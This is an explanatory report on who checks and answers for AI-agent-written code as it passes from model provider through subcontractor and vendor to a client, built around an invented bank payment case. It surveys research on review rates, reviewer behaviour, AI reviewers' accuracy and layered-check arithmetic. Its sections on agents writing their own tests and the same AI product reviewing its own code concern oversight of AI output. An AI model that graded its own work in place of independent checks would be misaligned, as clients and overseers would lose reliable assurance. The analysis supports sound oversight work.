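# Who checks and answers for AI-written code in outsourcing and subcontracting chains

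## How does AI-written code reach a client through several companies?

Banks, retailers and governments often hire services firms such as Accenture, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) to develop, test and maintain their software, and these firms may hand part of the work to smaller ones. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026) puts the annual revenue of India's IT industry alone at $315 billion. Engineers in this industry now use coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. The agent usually depends on a model from another company. Four organisations may therefore have been involved in producing a single line of code before it runs in a bank's payment system, and each can assume that another has checked it.

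The client is the organisation that commissions and runs the software. The services vendor contracts with the client to build or maintain it. A subcontractor does part of the vendor's work and has no contract with the client. Banking regulators call such a company a fourth party, meaning a supplier to the client's supplier. The model provider supplies the AI model behind the coding agent and usually deals only with the company that pays for the agent.

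### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A bank pays a services vendor $4 million for a payments module. The vendor pays a subcontractor $600,000 for part of it, including the function bank staff use to release held payments. The subcontractor pays $60,000 a year in model fees for the coding agent its engineers use.

The agent omits an authorisation check, the code that confirms a user has permission for the action they request. The function checks that the user has logged in, but not that they may release payments. Nobody notices the omission. Some time after the module goes live, thieves use a junior clerk's password to release held payments, and the bank loses $9 million.

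That loss is more than twice the vendor's whole fee, fifteen times the subcontractor's fee and 150 times a year of model fees. Each company closer to the source of the fault received a smaller fee.

### From the request to live operation

Practice varies with the contract and with whose systems hold the code, but a typical path begins with a specification, the client's list of what the software must do. One line in the bank's specification allows only authorised staff to release held payments. The vendor splits the specification into work orders and subcontracts some of them. Requirements can be lost each time the text is rewritten. If the rule about authorised staff is in a security annex that the vendor keeps, the subcontractor may receive an order for "a release function" that omits the rule. No code exists at this stage, so people can check only the wording of the documents.

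An engineer at the subcontractor then writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent starts a session. *How Anthropic is devouring IT services*, a post on Horses for Sources, the blog of the analyst firm HFS Research, describes one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. It reads the existing code, plans changes across several files, runs commands and tests, and tries again after a failure, without a person stepping in at each stage. The session can leave a log of prompts, commands and discarded drafts, which is the best evidence of how the code was written. The log stays with the subcontractor, and also on the model provider's systems for as long as the provider keeps it. The provider has no particular reason to know that the code is for a bank.

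The result becomes a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before they join the main code. Automated tests run on it and catch many problems, but only those somebody thought to test for, and often the agent has written the tests too. In the bank's case, all the tests pass. One confirms that a supervisor can release a payment, but none checks whether a clerk can do so too.

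The next step is code review, in which a person or tool other than the author inspects the proposed change before it is merged. How often and how closely people read agents' changes varies a good deal. The reviewer may not know that an agent wrote the change. Some coding tools name the agent in the change's record, but an engineer can turn this off, leaving only the engineer's name. Once the reviewer approves the change, the subcontractor merges it into its main code and delivers all of that code to the vendor.

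Much of the code's history is lost at delivery. The vendor may receive a finished package, or source code in one large batch, without the pull requests, the reviewers' comments or the session logs. It combines this with its own work and delivers the module to the bank. The bank runs the tests specified in the contract and gives its acceptance, the formal confirmation that a delivery meets the contract. Acceptance tests mostly check that the module works for its intended users. The release function works perfectly for them, and the bank deploys the module.

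The table applies when the subcontractor keeps the code on its own systems until delivery. If the subcontractor works inside the vendor's systems instead, the vendor can also see the pull request, the test results and the review, and can block the merge.

| Step | Who can see the code | Who can see that an agent wrote it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No new code yet | Nobody; the bank can set rules on agents here | Bank |
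| Work order | No new code yet | Nobody | Vendor |
| Subcontract | No new code yet | Nobody; the vendor can demand disclosure here | Vendor, and the bank if its contract gives it a veto over subcontractors |
| Prompt | Subcontractor (existing code) | The engineer, who chooses to use an agent | The engineer |
| Agent session | Subcontractor; the model provider's systems process it | Subcontractor and model provider | The engineer; the provider, by cutting off service |
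| Pull request | Subcontractor | Subcontractor, from a label or the session log | Subcontractor |
| Automated tests | Subcontractor | Subcontractor | Subcontractor, if a failed test blocks the merge |
| Review | Subcontractor's reviewer | The reviewer, if the label is still there | The reviewer |
| Merge | Subcontractor | Subcontractor | Whoever holds the right to merge |
| Delivery | Subcontractor and vendor | Subcontractor; the vendor if the subcontractor discloses it | Vendor |
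| Acceptance | Vendor; the bank if it receives source code | The bank only if the vendor knows and discloses it | Bank |
| Deployment | As at acceptance | As at acceptance | Bank |

The bank can stop the code at the beginning and end. In between, while people can still see what the agent did and why, a company that has no contract with the bank makes the decisions.

### Checking, accountability and liability

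Checking code means reading or testing it to find faults, though the checker may miss them. The accountable party must explain a failure and bear its consequences, whether or not it did the work. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to pay, which another party can enforce in court or arbitration.

One company can be responsible for checking the code, accountable for it and liable for it, but in a chain these roles tend to fall to different companies. In the invented case, the subcontractor's reviewer had the best chance to notice the missing check. The bank is accountable, because its customers and its supervisor will want an explanation from it and won't be satisfied to hear that a supplier's supplier used an agent. The vendor may be liable to the bank because it signed the contract for the module, although nobody at the vendor wrote the release function and perhaps nobody there read it.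 How much the vendor would owe depends on the liability cap, the most a party can owe under a contract.

People can wrongly infer that code has been checked because a company wrote it or is liable for it. A bank may assume that the vendor checked the code because the vendor is liable. The vendor may assume that the subcontractor reviewed it because the subcontractor wrote it. The subcontractor's reviewer, with forty other changes waiting, may rely on the vendor's tests and the bank's acceptance. Each of these beliefs is reasonable enough, but they can all be false at once.

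*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly build and deploy AI systems. It describes mapping the links between these organisations as a necessary step towards fixing this, partly because a map can show where regulators would have most effect.

### How common such chains are

The link between model providers and services vendors is easy to document because both sides advertise it. On 21 April, OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026) named seven partners that would bring its coding agent Codex to large companies and were already using it internally: Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and TCS. The same day, Cognizant (2026) announced that it was building Codex into its engineering work and aimed to make it a standard part of how the company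 builds and delivers software. By 30 October, Cognizant had organized more than 25,000 staff into a group focused on OpenAI's products, with Codex-based engineering among its first areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *Cognizant Organizes OpenAI Delivery Group of More Than 25,000 Professionals* (2026).

Anthropic has similar agreements. It announced in *Cognizant will make Claude available to 350,000 employees* that Cognizant would use Claude Code to speed up coding, testing and documentation. Channel Dive (2025) called that alliance recent in its coverage of Cognizant's third-quarter results, which places it in autumn 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic also had an agreement with Accenture, under which it expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on Claude and tens of thousands of the firm's developers to get Claude Code. The two companies' first target industries included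 financial services.

The number of people with access to an AI tool doesn't show how much delivered code the tool produced. Horses for Sources counts over one million practitioners "committed to Claude delivery" at Accenture, Deloitte, Infosys and Cognizant. Its figures for three of the four add up to 850,000, and most of those people belong to workforces where everyone was given access, including people who don't write code.

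The best late-2026 figure for AI use in an outsourcing vendor's software development comes from Cognizant. Gandharv (2026), in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*, reported on 29 October that over 50% of the company's software development was "AI-assisted" at the end of the third quarter. A year earlier, Kannan (2025), in *Cognizant raises 2025 revenue growth guidance*, reported that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of AI-written code grew from 30% to 50%. Assisted development can include an engineer who accepts a few suggested lines or asks an agent for test data, so the share that AI wrote in 2026 could be well below half. Both figures are also one company's statements to its investors, and they are weak evidence about other vendors.

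Gandharv also describes a real chain from client to agent. A seven-person Cognizant team used Cognition's coding agent, Devin, to convert old software for the OdysseyONE platform of its client, Odyssey Logistics. Cognizant put the gain in delivery throughput at roughly a third and Odyssey's net saving at 37% compared with the conventional approach, but neither figure measures faults.

The subcontractor is much harder to find. Cen and colleagues' map covers about 9,700 organisations found in more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. They began their searches from 36 large model providers, so coverage is densest there, and they warn that public documents omit private deals. Companies rarely announce deals like a $600,000 subcontract between two services firms. So there is good evidence that large vendors use coding agents on clients' software, but little on how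 often a further company stands between the vendor and the agent.

### Who keeps the savings

Clients know that agents save labour, and they want a share of the savings. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian vendor, told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that clients were demanding the same work faster and for 25% to 30% less. Cognizant and the truck maker Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split the savings from AI, according to people familiar with the terms. The chief executive of Tech Mahindra complained that some rivals were guaranteeing prices that assumed productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years. Infosys had walked away from some contracts as uneconomic.

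Some clients are renegotiating IT services contracts before renewal because AI has raised productivity. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, found this most visible in software development, testing and application maintenance, where clients ask for lower prices, more work at the same price or a share of the gains. If three engineers can now do the work of five, a client that pays by headcount has reason to ask why it should still pay for five. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that such renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread, and that most involved large clients able to measure the gains.

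Price cuts can affect checking because review is labour too. A cut of 25% to 30% on the bank's $4 million would be $1 million to $1.2 million, more than the subcontractor's entire fee. The vendor can afford that and still pay people to read the agent's code if the agent has removed most of the cost of writing it. If the agent saves less than the vendor promised, the vendor has to cut hours elsewhere, and review is easy to trim because the client rarely sees it.

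The form of payment also affects the vendor's incentive to review code. The vendor can bill the client for review time under an hourly contract, but under a fixed price that time reduces its own margin. Gandharv reports that fixed-price and transaction-based work made up nearly 58% of Cognizant's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up more than five percentage points from four years earlier. A fixed price also gives the vendor a reason to check the code, since it usually repairs defects at its own expense. But that incentive applies to defects that are noticed early, and a missing authorisation check can go unnoticed because it causes no problems for honest users.

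The large vendors have so far stayed profitable despite the pressure. *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports operating margins of 24% at TCS and 21% at Infosys for July to September 2026. Vendors with those margins could pay for more checking, but their accounts don't show whether they do, because a firm can hold its margin either by writing code more cheaply or by reading less of it.

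### When the model provider is also the vendor

Since May 2026 the two leading American model providers have also been selling implementation work through companies that they own or helped to found. OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, on 11 May with more than $4 billion of initial investment. The company's engineers work inside client organisations, where they design, build, test and deploy systems on OpenAI's models. About 150 of them were to come from the consulting firm Tomoro, and buying a second firm in July brought the number into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

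Anthropic chose a looser arrangement. On 4 May 2026, it announced a venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to serve mid-sized companies, including community banks (*Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, judged that this put Anthropic in direct competition with the largest consulting firms. The venture opened in July as Ode with Anthropic, which Hellman & Friedman (2026) described as a standalone company with Anthropic engineers at the core of its operations.

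Both firms mainly build AI systems into clients' operations, a business that overlaps with ordinary software outsourcing but is not the same. The older arrangement also continues. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reported in August that IBM's consultants would deploy OpenAI's models with help from engineers trained by OpenAI. The consulting firm Capgemini is both a Codex partner and an investor in the Deployment Company.

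When links in the chain merge, the client has fewer handovers at which the record of an agent's work could be lost. A bank that hired the Deployment Company would also have a contract with a company the model provider controls. But it would lose a potential outside check, because the firm that tests the agent's output would belong to the firm that sells the agent. The Spanish bank BBVA, a founding partner of the Deployment Company, has already worked with OpenAI in this way. Zhao Ying (赵颖), relaying a Wall Street Journal report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes how an OpenAI engineer helped the bank build a tool for analysing credit risk. The engineer's design included agents that audited other agents' credit analysis, though not code, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The design may well be sound, but the bank got both the work and the method of checking it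 from one supplier.

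## Does anyone read the code that agents write, and what does reading it catch?

To catch the error, the subcontractor's reviewer would have had to read the change and notice that it lacked an authorisation check. Most measurements of how often people review agents' code come from open-source projects on GitHub, a code-hosting website where anyone can download a pull request's history. Companies seldom publish their review histories. The review rates below therefore describe open-source projects and apply to outsourced work only by analogy.

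### How often anyone reviews agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by agents, 10.1% only by humans, and 31.1% by both. Humans took part in a recorded review of about 16% of all the pull requests.

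That looks like neglect of agents' code in particular. But Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written with human-written requests in the projects that had both, and the neglect largely disappears:

| In the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed by agents only (share of reviewed) | 57.6% | 52.9% |
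| Reviewed by humans only (share of reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by both (share of reviewed) | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| With any human reviewer (share of all) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Agents' changes were reviewed slightly more often than people's changes, and humans took part in reviewing both about equally often. But review by humans alone was three times as common for people's changes. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Most of the other human comments fall into a category that mixes detailed criticism with remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the size of that category overstates how much people evaluated the code.

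The 61.4% figure also depends heavily on which projects are counted. Excluding the shared projects leaves 23,980 agent-written requests in projects with no human-written requests in the dataset, and about 74% of those requests had no recorded review. Some of these projects may consist of one person working with an agent, with no colleague to ask for a review, though Duma and colleagues did not test this. A subcontractor with a team of engineers probably resembles the shared projects more closely.

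Unrecorded review limits both results. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Duma and colleagues count such a request as unreviewed because they can't distinguish it from one that nobody read. People may therefore have read some of the 61.4%, and some of the requests on which only agents left a review. Unrecorded reading could also bias the comparison in either direction, because the engineer who prompted an agent may have studied its code before opening the request, and a colleague may have read a trusted co-worker's change and approved it without comment. So the near-equal rates of human involvement don't prove that people read both kinds of code equally often or equally well. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

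More recent data suggest that human review has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used full project histories. It found that the share of agents' merged requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate, about 14%, by early 2026. That is far below the roughly 70% of requests, whether written by agents or people, on which Duma and colleagues saw no human reviewer. At least part of the gap arises because the 2026 paper counted only merged requests, which somebody had decided to accept.

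Agarwal and colleagues also found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' requests. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. The developer's check counts as independent review only if the agent is treated as the author; otherwise, nobody but the author has examined the code. Agarwal and colleagues report that this choice determines whether the rate of independent review for agents' code is above or below the rate for human-written code.

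The stricter reading seems better for a subcontractor. If the work order omitted the rule about authorised staff, the engineer would leave it out of the prompt and would not think to check for it when reading the code. A colleague with the same work order might also miss the fault, but could at least ask who is allowed to release a payment.

Agents also review agent-written code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 84% of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and a model may repeat its own mistakes when it checks its own work. The practice barely existed in early 2025 and grew more than a hundredfold within two quarters. The counts are lower bounds because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb accepted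 only clear signatures of a particular product. People may also have reviewed the same requests. In the more popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, the rate was much higher, with an agent taking part in reviewing about 35% of agents' requests.

A vendor could thus say truthfully that every change had a review when the only reviewer was the tool that wrote the code.

### What reviewers want before they start

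In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries why a reviewer reads one change and puts off another, which pull-request histories don't explain. The researchers emailed reviewers from projects with known agent activity and developers from established open-source projects, and reached others through LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Recruitment leaned towards open source, so the answers may apply less well to paid outsourcing work.

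Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed, first from a human author and then from an AI. Willingness was lower for the AI in all eight cases. The largest drop was for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. 52.3% would probably accept refactoring from a person, but only 19.7% from an agent. Even for documentation, the figure fell from 85.4% to 66.9%. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller, because the AI question always came second and its wording referred to a human explanation.

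Few respondents would accept a change to security-sensitive code, including code that controls logins and permissions, without an explanation. The share was 8.4% for a person's change and 5.4% for an agent's, so authorship made little difference. The bank's release function is security-sensitive, so a reviewer who thought like these respondents would have asked questions, provided they recognised it as such. But the work order called it "a release function", and the agent had left out the part that would have shown it involved permissions.

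Few respondents would refuse to review code just because AI wrote it, but they did set conditions. Two thirds wanted the tests to pass before they began, 57% wanted a clear description of the change, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing a review was a vague, generic description, which 65% cited. About half would also postpone reviewing a very large change that its author had not split up, or one that altered the software's behaviour without adding tests.

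Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. Unlike technical debt, where shortcuts in code create work later, it burdens reviewers immediately with extra checks, repeated questions and delay. One respondent objected to a tool that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Even a correct change can create a lot of this work.

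An open-source maintainer can avoid this debt by closing the pull request. That is harder for a reviewer at a subcontractor, whose employer has promised a delivery date and who works on the same team as the code's author. If the reviewer approves the change anyway, the debt passes with the code to the vendor, which has a harder job because it may see none of the code's history. Rahman and colleagues didn't study such handovers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the code being open source.

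### How people say they check agents' code, and how they read it

A companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), describes what the same respondents do once they start reviewing. It found that 64.9% had less initial trust in agents' pull requests than in people's. For human-written code, the most common reason to approve, chosen by 41.0%, was that tests covered the risky behaviour. For agents' code, 23.8% chose that reason, while 55.2% relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases.

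Respondents also said they would be stricter with agents' code when they were unsure about part of a change. If time ran out before the doubt was resolved, 43.9% would block an agent's change until someone resolved it, compared with 19.4% for a person's change. When an agent had written complicated logic, more of them would run or inspect tests (65.0%, against 52.1% for a person's code) and more would rewrite part of the logic themselves to compare (20.5% against 11.1%). Fewer would ask for clarification, perhaps because they doubted that the person who prompted the agent could explain the code.

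Rahman and colleagues had respondents rank eight review tasks by the time they take. With agents' code, running the program moved up the list, and understanding the intent of the change from its description moved down. This shift is less reassuring for a fault like the bank's, because running the release function as a supervisor would only confirm that it works. A reviewer would find the fault by comparing the function with the rule about authorised staff, or by trying it as a clerk. Of the 158 respondents who found agents' code harder to approve, 40.5% cited missing knowledge of the project and its business rules, the most common reason.

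The evidence so far is self-reported, but Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to observe 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. Each participant reviewed four short Python files. Some sections carried a label attributing them to an invented AI tool and showing the prompt it had supposedly received. People had in fact written all the code, and each section carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code itself could not explain the result.

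Participants looked longer at sections labelled as AI code. The extra time was negligible for simple code and reached 60%, or about 15 seconds, for a section of 25 lines. But the distance their eyes jumped between resting points did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on "AI" code without reading it more thoroughly, although many had said in interviews that they were more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the experiment did not measure how many the participants found, so it does not show whether the extra time helped. It might have, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking work in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more faults.

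Fourteen participants also used the prompt in their review, and seven of them treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. That is a sensible way to catch an agent that misunderstood its instructions, but it would fail on the release function, because the prompt left out the rule and the code matches the prompt.

### What human review catches

Research from before coding agents supports the general belief that review prevents defects. In *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of studies published from 2013 to 2025, Yang, Gao and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed commits (saved sets of changes to a project) were twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the circumstances in which teams skip review, such as urgent repairs. The finding also doesn't measure how many defects reviewers miss. Finding defects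 is only part of what reviewers do. Khojah and colleagues note that most changes resulting from code review concern structure and documentation rather than what the program does.

Developers accepted more incorrect code revisions when the code was more complex, according to an experiment by Singh and colleagues that Rahman and colleagues summarise in their companion paper. The researchers asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. They varied the code's complexity and whether the code was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect.

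Other experiments with authorship labels had mixed results. In an older eye-tracking and brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. Tang and colleagues found that knowing code came from a language model led 28 students to put more effort into some kinds of checking and improved some of their results. Together, the experiments give weak support to the idea that disclosure alone makes reviewers catch more. A subcontractor that removes the agent's name from a change hides something the vendor may want to know, but a lost requirement probably harms the review more.

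When a change is large, reviewers also have little to tell them which parts to check most closely. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops with 17 practitioners, most of whom had often reviewed agents' changes across three or more files. Asked which problems were dangerous, participants gave 12 of their 17 votes to the difficulty of judging how far to trust the code. Agents present risky and routine parts of a change with the same confidence. For example, in a payments module with hundreds of changed lines, the few that release money look much like the rest.

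*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites activity data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. The figure doesn't show whether reviewers spent the extra time reading more closely or untangling larger changes, or whether they found more faults. Either way, a vendor on a fixed price bears the cost. A team that planned its review hours before adopting agents would need nearly twice as many to keep up, even if the number of pull requests stayed the same.

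### How many faults agents leave to find

On the broadest measure, agents' code is not clearly worse than people's. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human-written code with code from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models using static-analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. In Python, the tools flagged 55.5% of the human-written samples and 62.5% of Qwen's. Human-written code had 429,247 findings in total, fewer than Qwen's 574,916 but more than OpenAI's or DeepSeek's.

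The ranking depends on which findings one counts. More than half of those in human-written code concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect. Without a large group of these, the human total falls to about 227,000, close to the OpenAI figure. Many findings are also minor, such as a class with too few methods. Static analysis tools can compare large amounts of code consistently, but they could not have checked the code against the bank's requirement that only certain staff release payments.

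Estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure vary with the method. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling's finding that 45% of samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who scanned 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of them. Neither figure is compared with a human baseline, so neither shows that people would have written safer code. Both predate the models of late 2026.

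A third measurement is closer to the bank's problem because it covers code that passes its tests but is still wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source projects and tests the patches they write. Other researchers later built stronger tests for the same problems. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 patches from 39 agents that pass the original tests and found that 18.6% of them fail the stronger ones. Some of those failures are debatable, because the stronger tests derive from the official solution and may check for details that the problem never mentioned. Still, a client that accepts code based on agreed tests should expect some faulty code to pass. The benchmark also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people's patches would do better.

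### How well AI reviewers do

If people can't keep up, a second model can review each change for a few cents. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well this works on 90 agent-written patches for Django, an open-source framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official solution.

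| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort | Mean cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | under $0.01 |

Every model did better with more effort, but even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer. If agents submitted 1,000 Django patches that passed their tests and 167 were wrong, the share Shen and colleagues counted for that project, Opus at medium effort would approve about 79 of the wrong patches and reject about 48 of the correct ones. Correct patches would make up 91% of those approved, up from 83% of those submitted. That is a useful gain for less than ten cents a review, but about one in eleven approved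 patches would still be wrong. Nobody gave the same patches to human reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would do better.

These findings could be off in either direction. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has AI review code before it goes further. The researchers registered their plan in advance for Opus only and ran the other two models as exploratory tests. They also changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were in, though the main conclusions also held under the original labels. Most importantly, another AI judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem description may not require what the failing test checks, so some approvals counted as missed faults may have been reasonable.

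An AI reviewer seems to catch more wrong patches when the description clearly requires the missing behaviour. By the same judgement, only six wrong patches had such a description, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of them. It accepted 17 of the 32 whose requirement was doubtful. Six patches are too few to give a rate, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern from planted bugs. Some of its functions broke conventions that nobody could work out from the code, such as an insurance formula that divides by 365 days where the convention uses the actual number. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on how well hidden the convention was and which model did the review. Each experiment used only five functions, so the range shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is.

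The line in the bank's specification that restricts who may release payments is such a convention. An AI reviewer given that line could compare it with the function and find the check missing. If the reviewer had only the work order, it would find that the function confirms the user has logged in and then releases the payment. It might still flag the lack of a permissions check, since that is a common precaution in payment software, but it would have no information about which staff are authorised.

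AI reviewers' comments can be more useful than their verdicts. Across all models and settings, Shen and colleagues recorded 495 reviews of wrong patches. The models rejected the patch in 205 of them, sometimes for reasons other than the defect that the stronger test checks for. They named that defect in 146 of the rejections, and in another 111 reviews they described it but approved the patch anyway. Someone who read only the verdicts would therefore get a warning in 41% of the reviews, while someone who read every comment would find the defect described in 52%. AI models also classified the comments, and no person checked the classifications. Of 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the project's official solution shares.

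*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The AI suggestions may have been worse, less trusted or too numerous to read, so the adoption rate doesn't measure how often the AI was right. Adopted AI suggestions were also followed by larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones, which is a problem if complexity makes the next reviewer more likely to accept faulty code. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

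### Which findings carry over to outsourced work

None of these studies set out to measure review inside outsourced projects. Their findings about reading should apply there best, because they depend on the code and on what the reader knows. Complex code is hard to judge in any project, and a reviewer who doesn't know a requirement can't check the code against it. Outsourcing probably makes missing requirements a bigger problem, because an open-source reviewer can usually look up the original discussion of an issue, while a subcontractor's reviewer may have only a work order that someone at the vendor rewrote from the client's text.

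The AI reviewers' results should broadly hold for services vendors, who can buy the same models, but the exact rates may differ. Given only the problem description, Opus reproduced two thirds of the changed lines that the description did not contain, so its training data evidently included many of Django's official fixes, which are public. Opus accepted wrong patches more often on problems whose fix it could fully reproduce. Reviewing a bank's private code would avoid that source of error, but the model would also have less information about how the system works, and no one has shown which effect is larger.

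Open-source review rates are the riskiest figures to apply to outsourced work. A vendor's contract may require a second engineer to approve every change, and the code repository can block merges that lack this approval. These rules would push recorded review rates well above those in open source. They would not guarantee that anyone reads the code, because an engineer with forty changes waiting can approve one in a few seconds, and the record would look the same as if the engineer had read it.

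Open-source maintainers and subcontractors also have different reasons to review code carefully. Maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept, and strangers can read it for years. A subcontractor hands its code over and may never see it run, and few people outside the chain can ever read it. But its engineers are paid to review, know their colleagues and can lose a customer over bad work. It isn't obvious whether subcontractors review more or less carefully as a result, so a client that wants to know would need figures from its own vendor. The most informative figure would be the share of merged changes that someone other than the prompting engineer had read with the client's requirements at hand.

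## Why can several layers of checking catch less than one careful check?

Automated tests, a code review and acceptance all missed the absent authorisation check in the bank's release function. Extra layers of checking usually reduce the number of faults that survive. They can help less than expected because people check less carefully when they expect others to check too, or because every layer misses the same faults. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how large these effects must be before several layers catch fewer faults than one careful reviewer.

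### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60% of faults and misses 40%. These figures are assumed, but the best AI reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment caught a similar share of wrong patches, 55%. Suppose also that three such reviewers check the same code and their misses are independent, so a fault that one misses is no harder than average for the others to catch. All three would then miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the faults.

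Suppose three people review the same code, and each relaxes because two others will also look. If each catches only 25% of the faults, then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42.2%, of the faults get through. That is slightly more than if one person had reviewed the code carefully.

The same formula gives the break-even point. If each reviewer catches a share p of the faults, three independent reviewers together miss (1 − p)³ of them. This is below 40% only if each reviewer catches more than about 26.3%, because the cube root of 0.4 is about 0.737. With two reviewers, each must catch more than about 36.8%.

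Three reviewers catch less than one careful reviewer only if all three become less careful, and a fall from 60% to 26% is steep. If one still catches 60% of faults while the others drop to 25%, only 22.5% of faults survive. A layer that only accepts or rejects code can't add faults, so it does harm only by making somebody else less careful. That could easily happen in an outsourcing chain, where each company can believe that another is doing the careful check.

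Reviewers' independence matters at least as much as their effort. Suppose 30% of faults break a rule that nobody gave the reviewers, so no reviewer can see them. A reviewer who finds six out of every seven visible faults still catches 60% of all faults. Three such reviewers together find nearly all the visible faults, but 30.2% of all faults still get through, and even a tenth reviewer would hardly change that. The break-even rate, which each of three reviewers must reach to match one who catches 60%, also rises from 26.3% to 33.4%.

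| Reviewers | Share each catches | Faults that get past all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 60% | 40% |
| Three careful, independent | 60% | 6.4% |
| One careful and two relaxed, independent | 60%, 25%, 25% | 22.5% |
| Three relaxed, independent | 25% | 42.2% |
| Three careful, with 30% of faults invisible to all | 60% | 30.2% |
| Three careful, who all miss the same faults | 60% | 40% |

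The missing authorisation check is among the invisible 30%, because the work order left out the rule and the bank tested the function only with staff who were allowed to use it.

### Layers that share a model, tests or a specification

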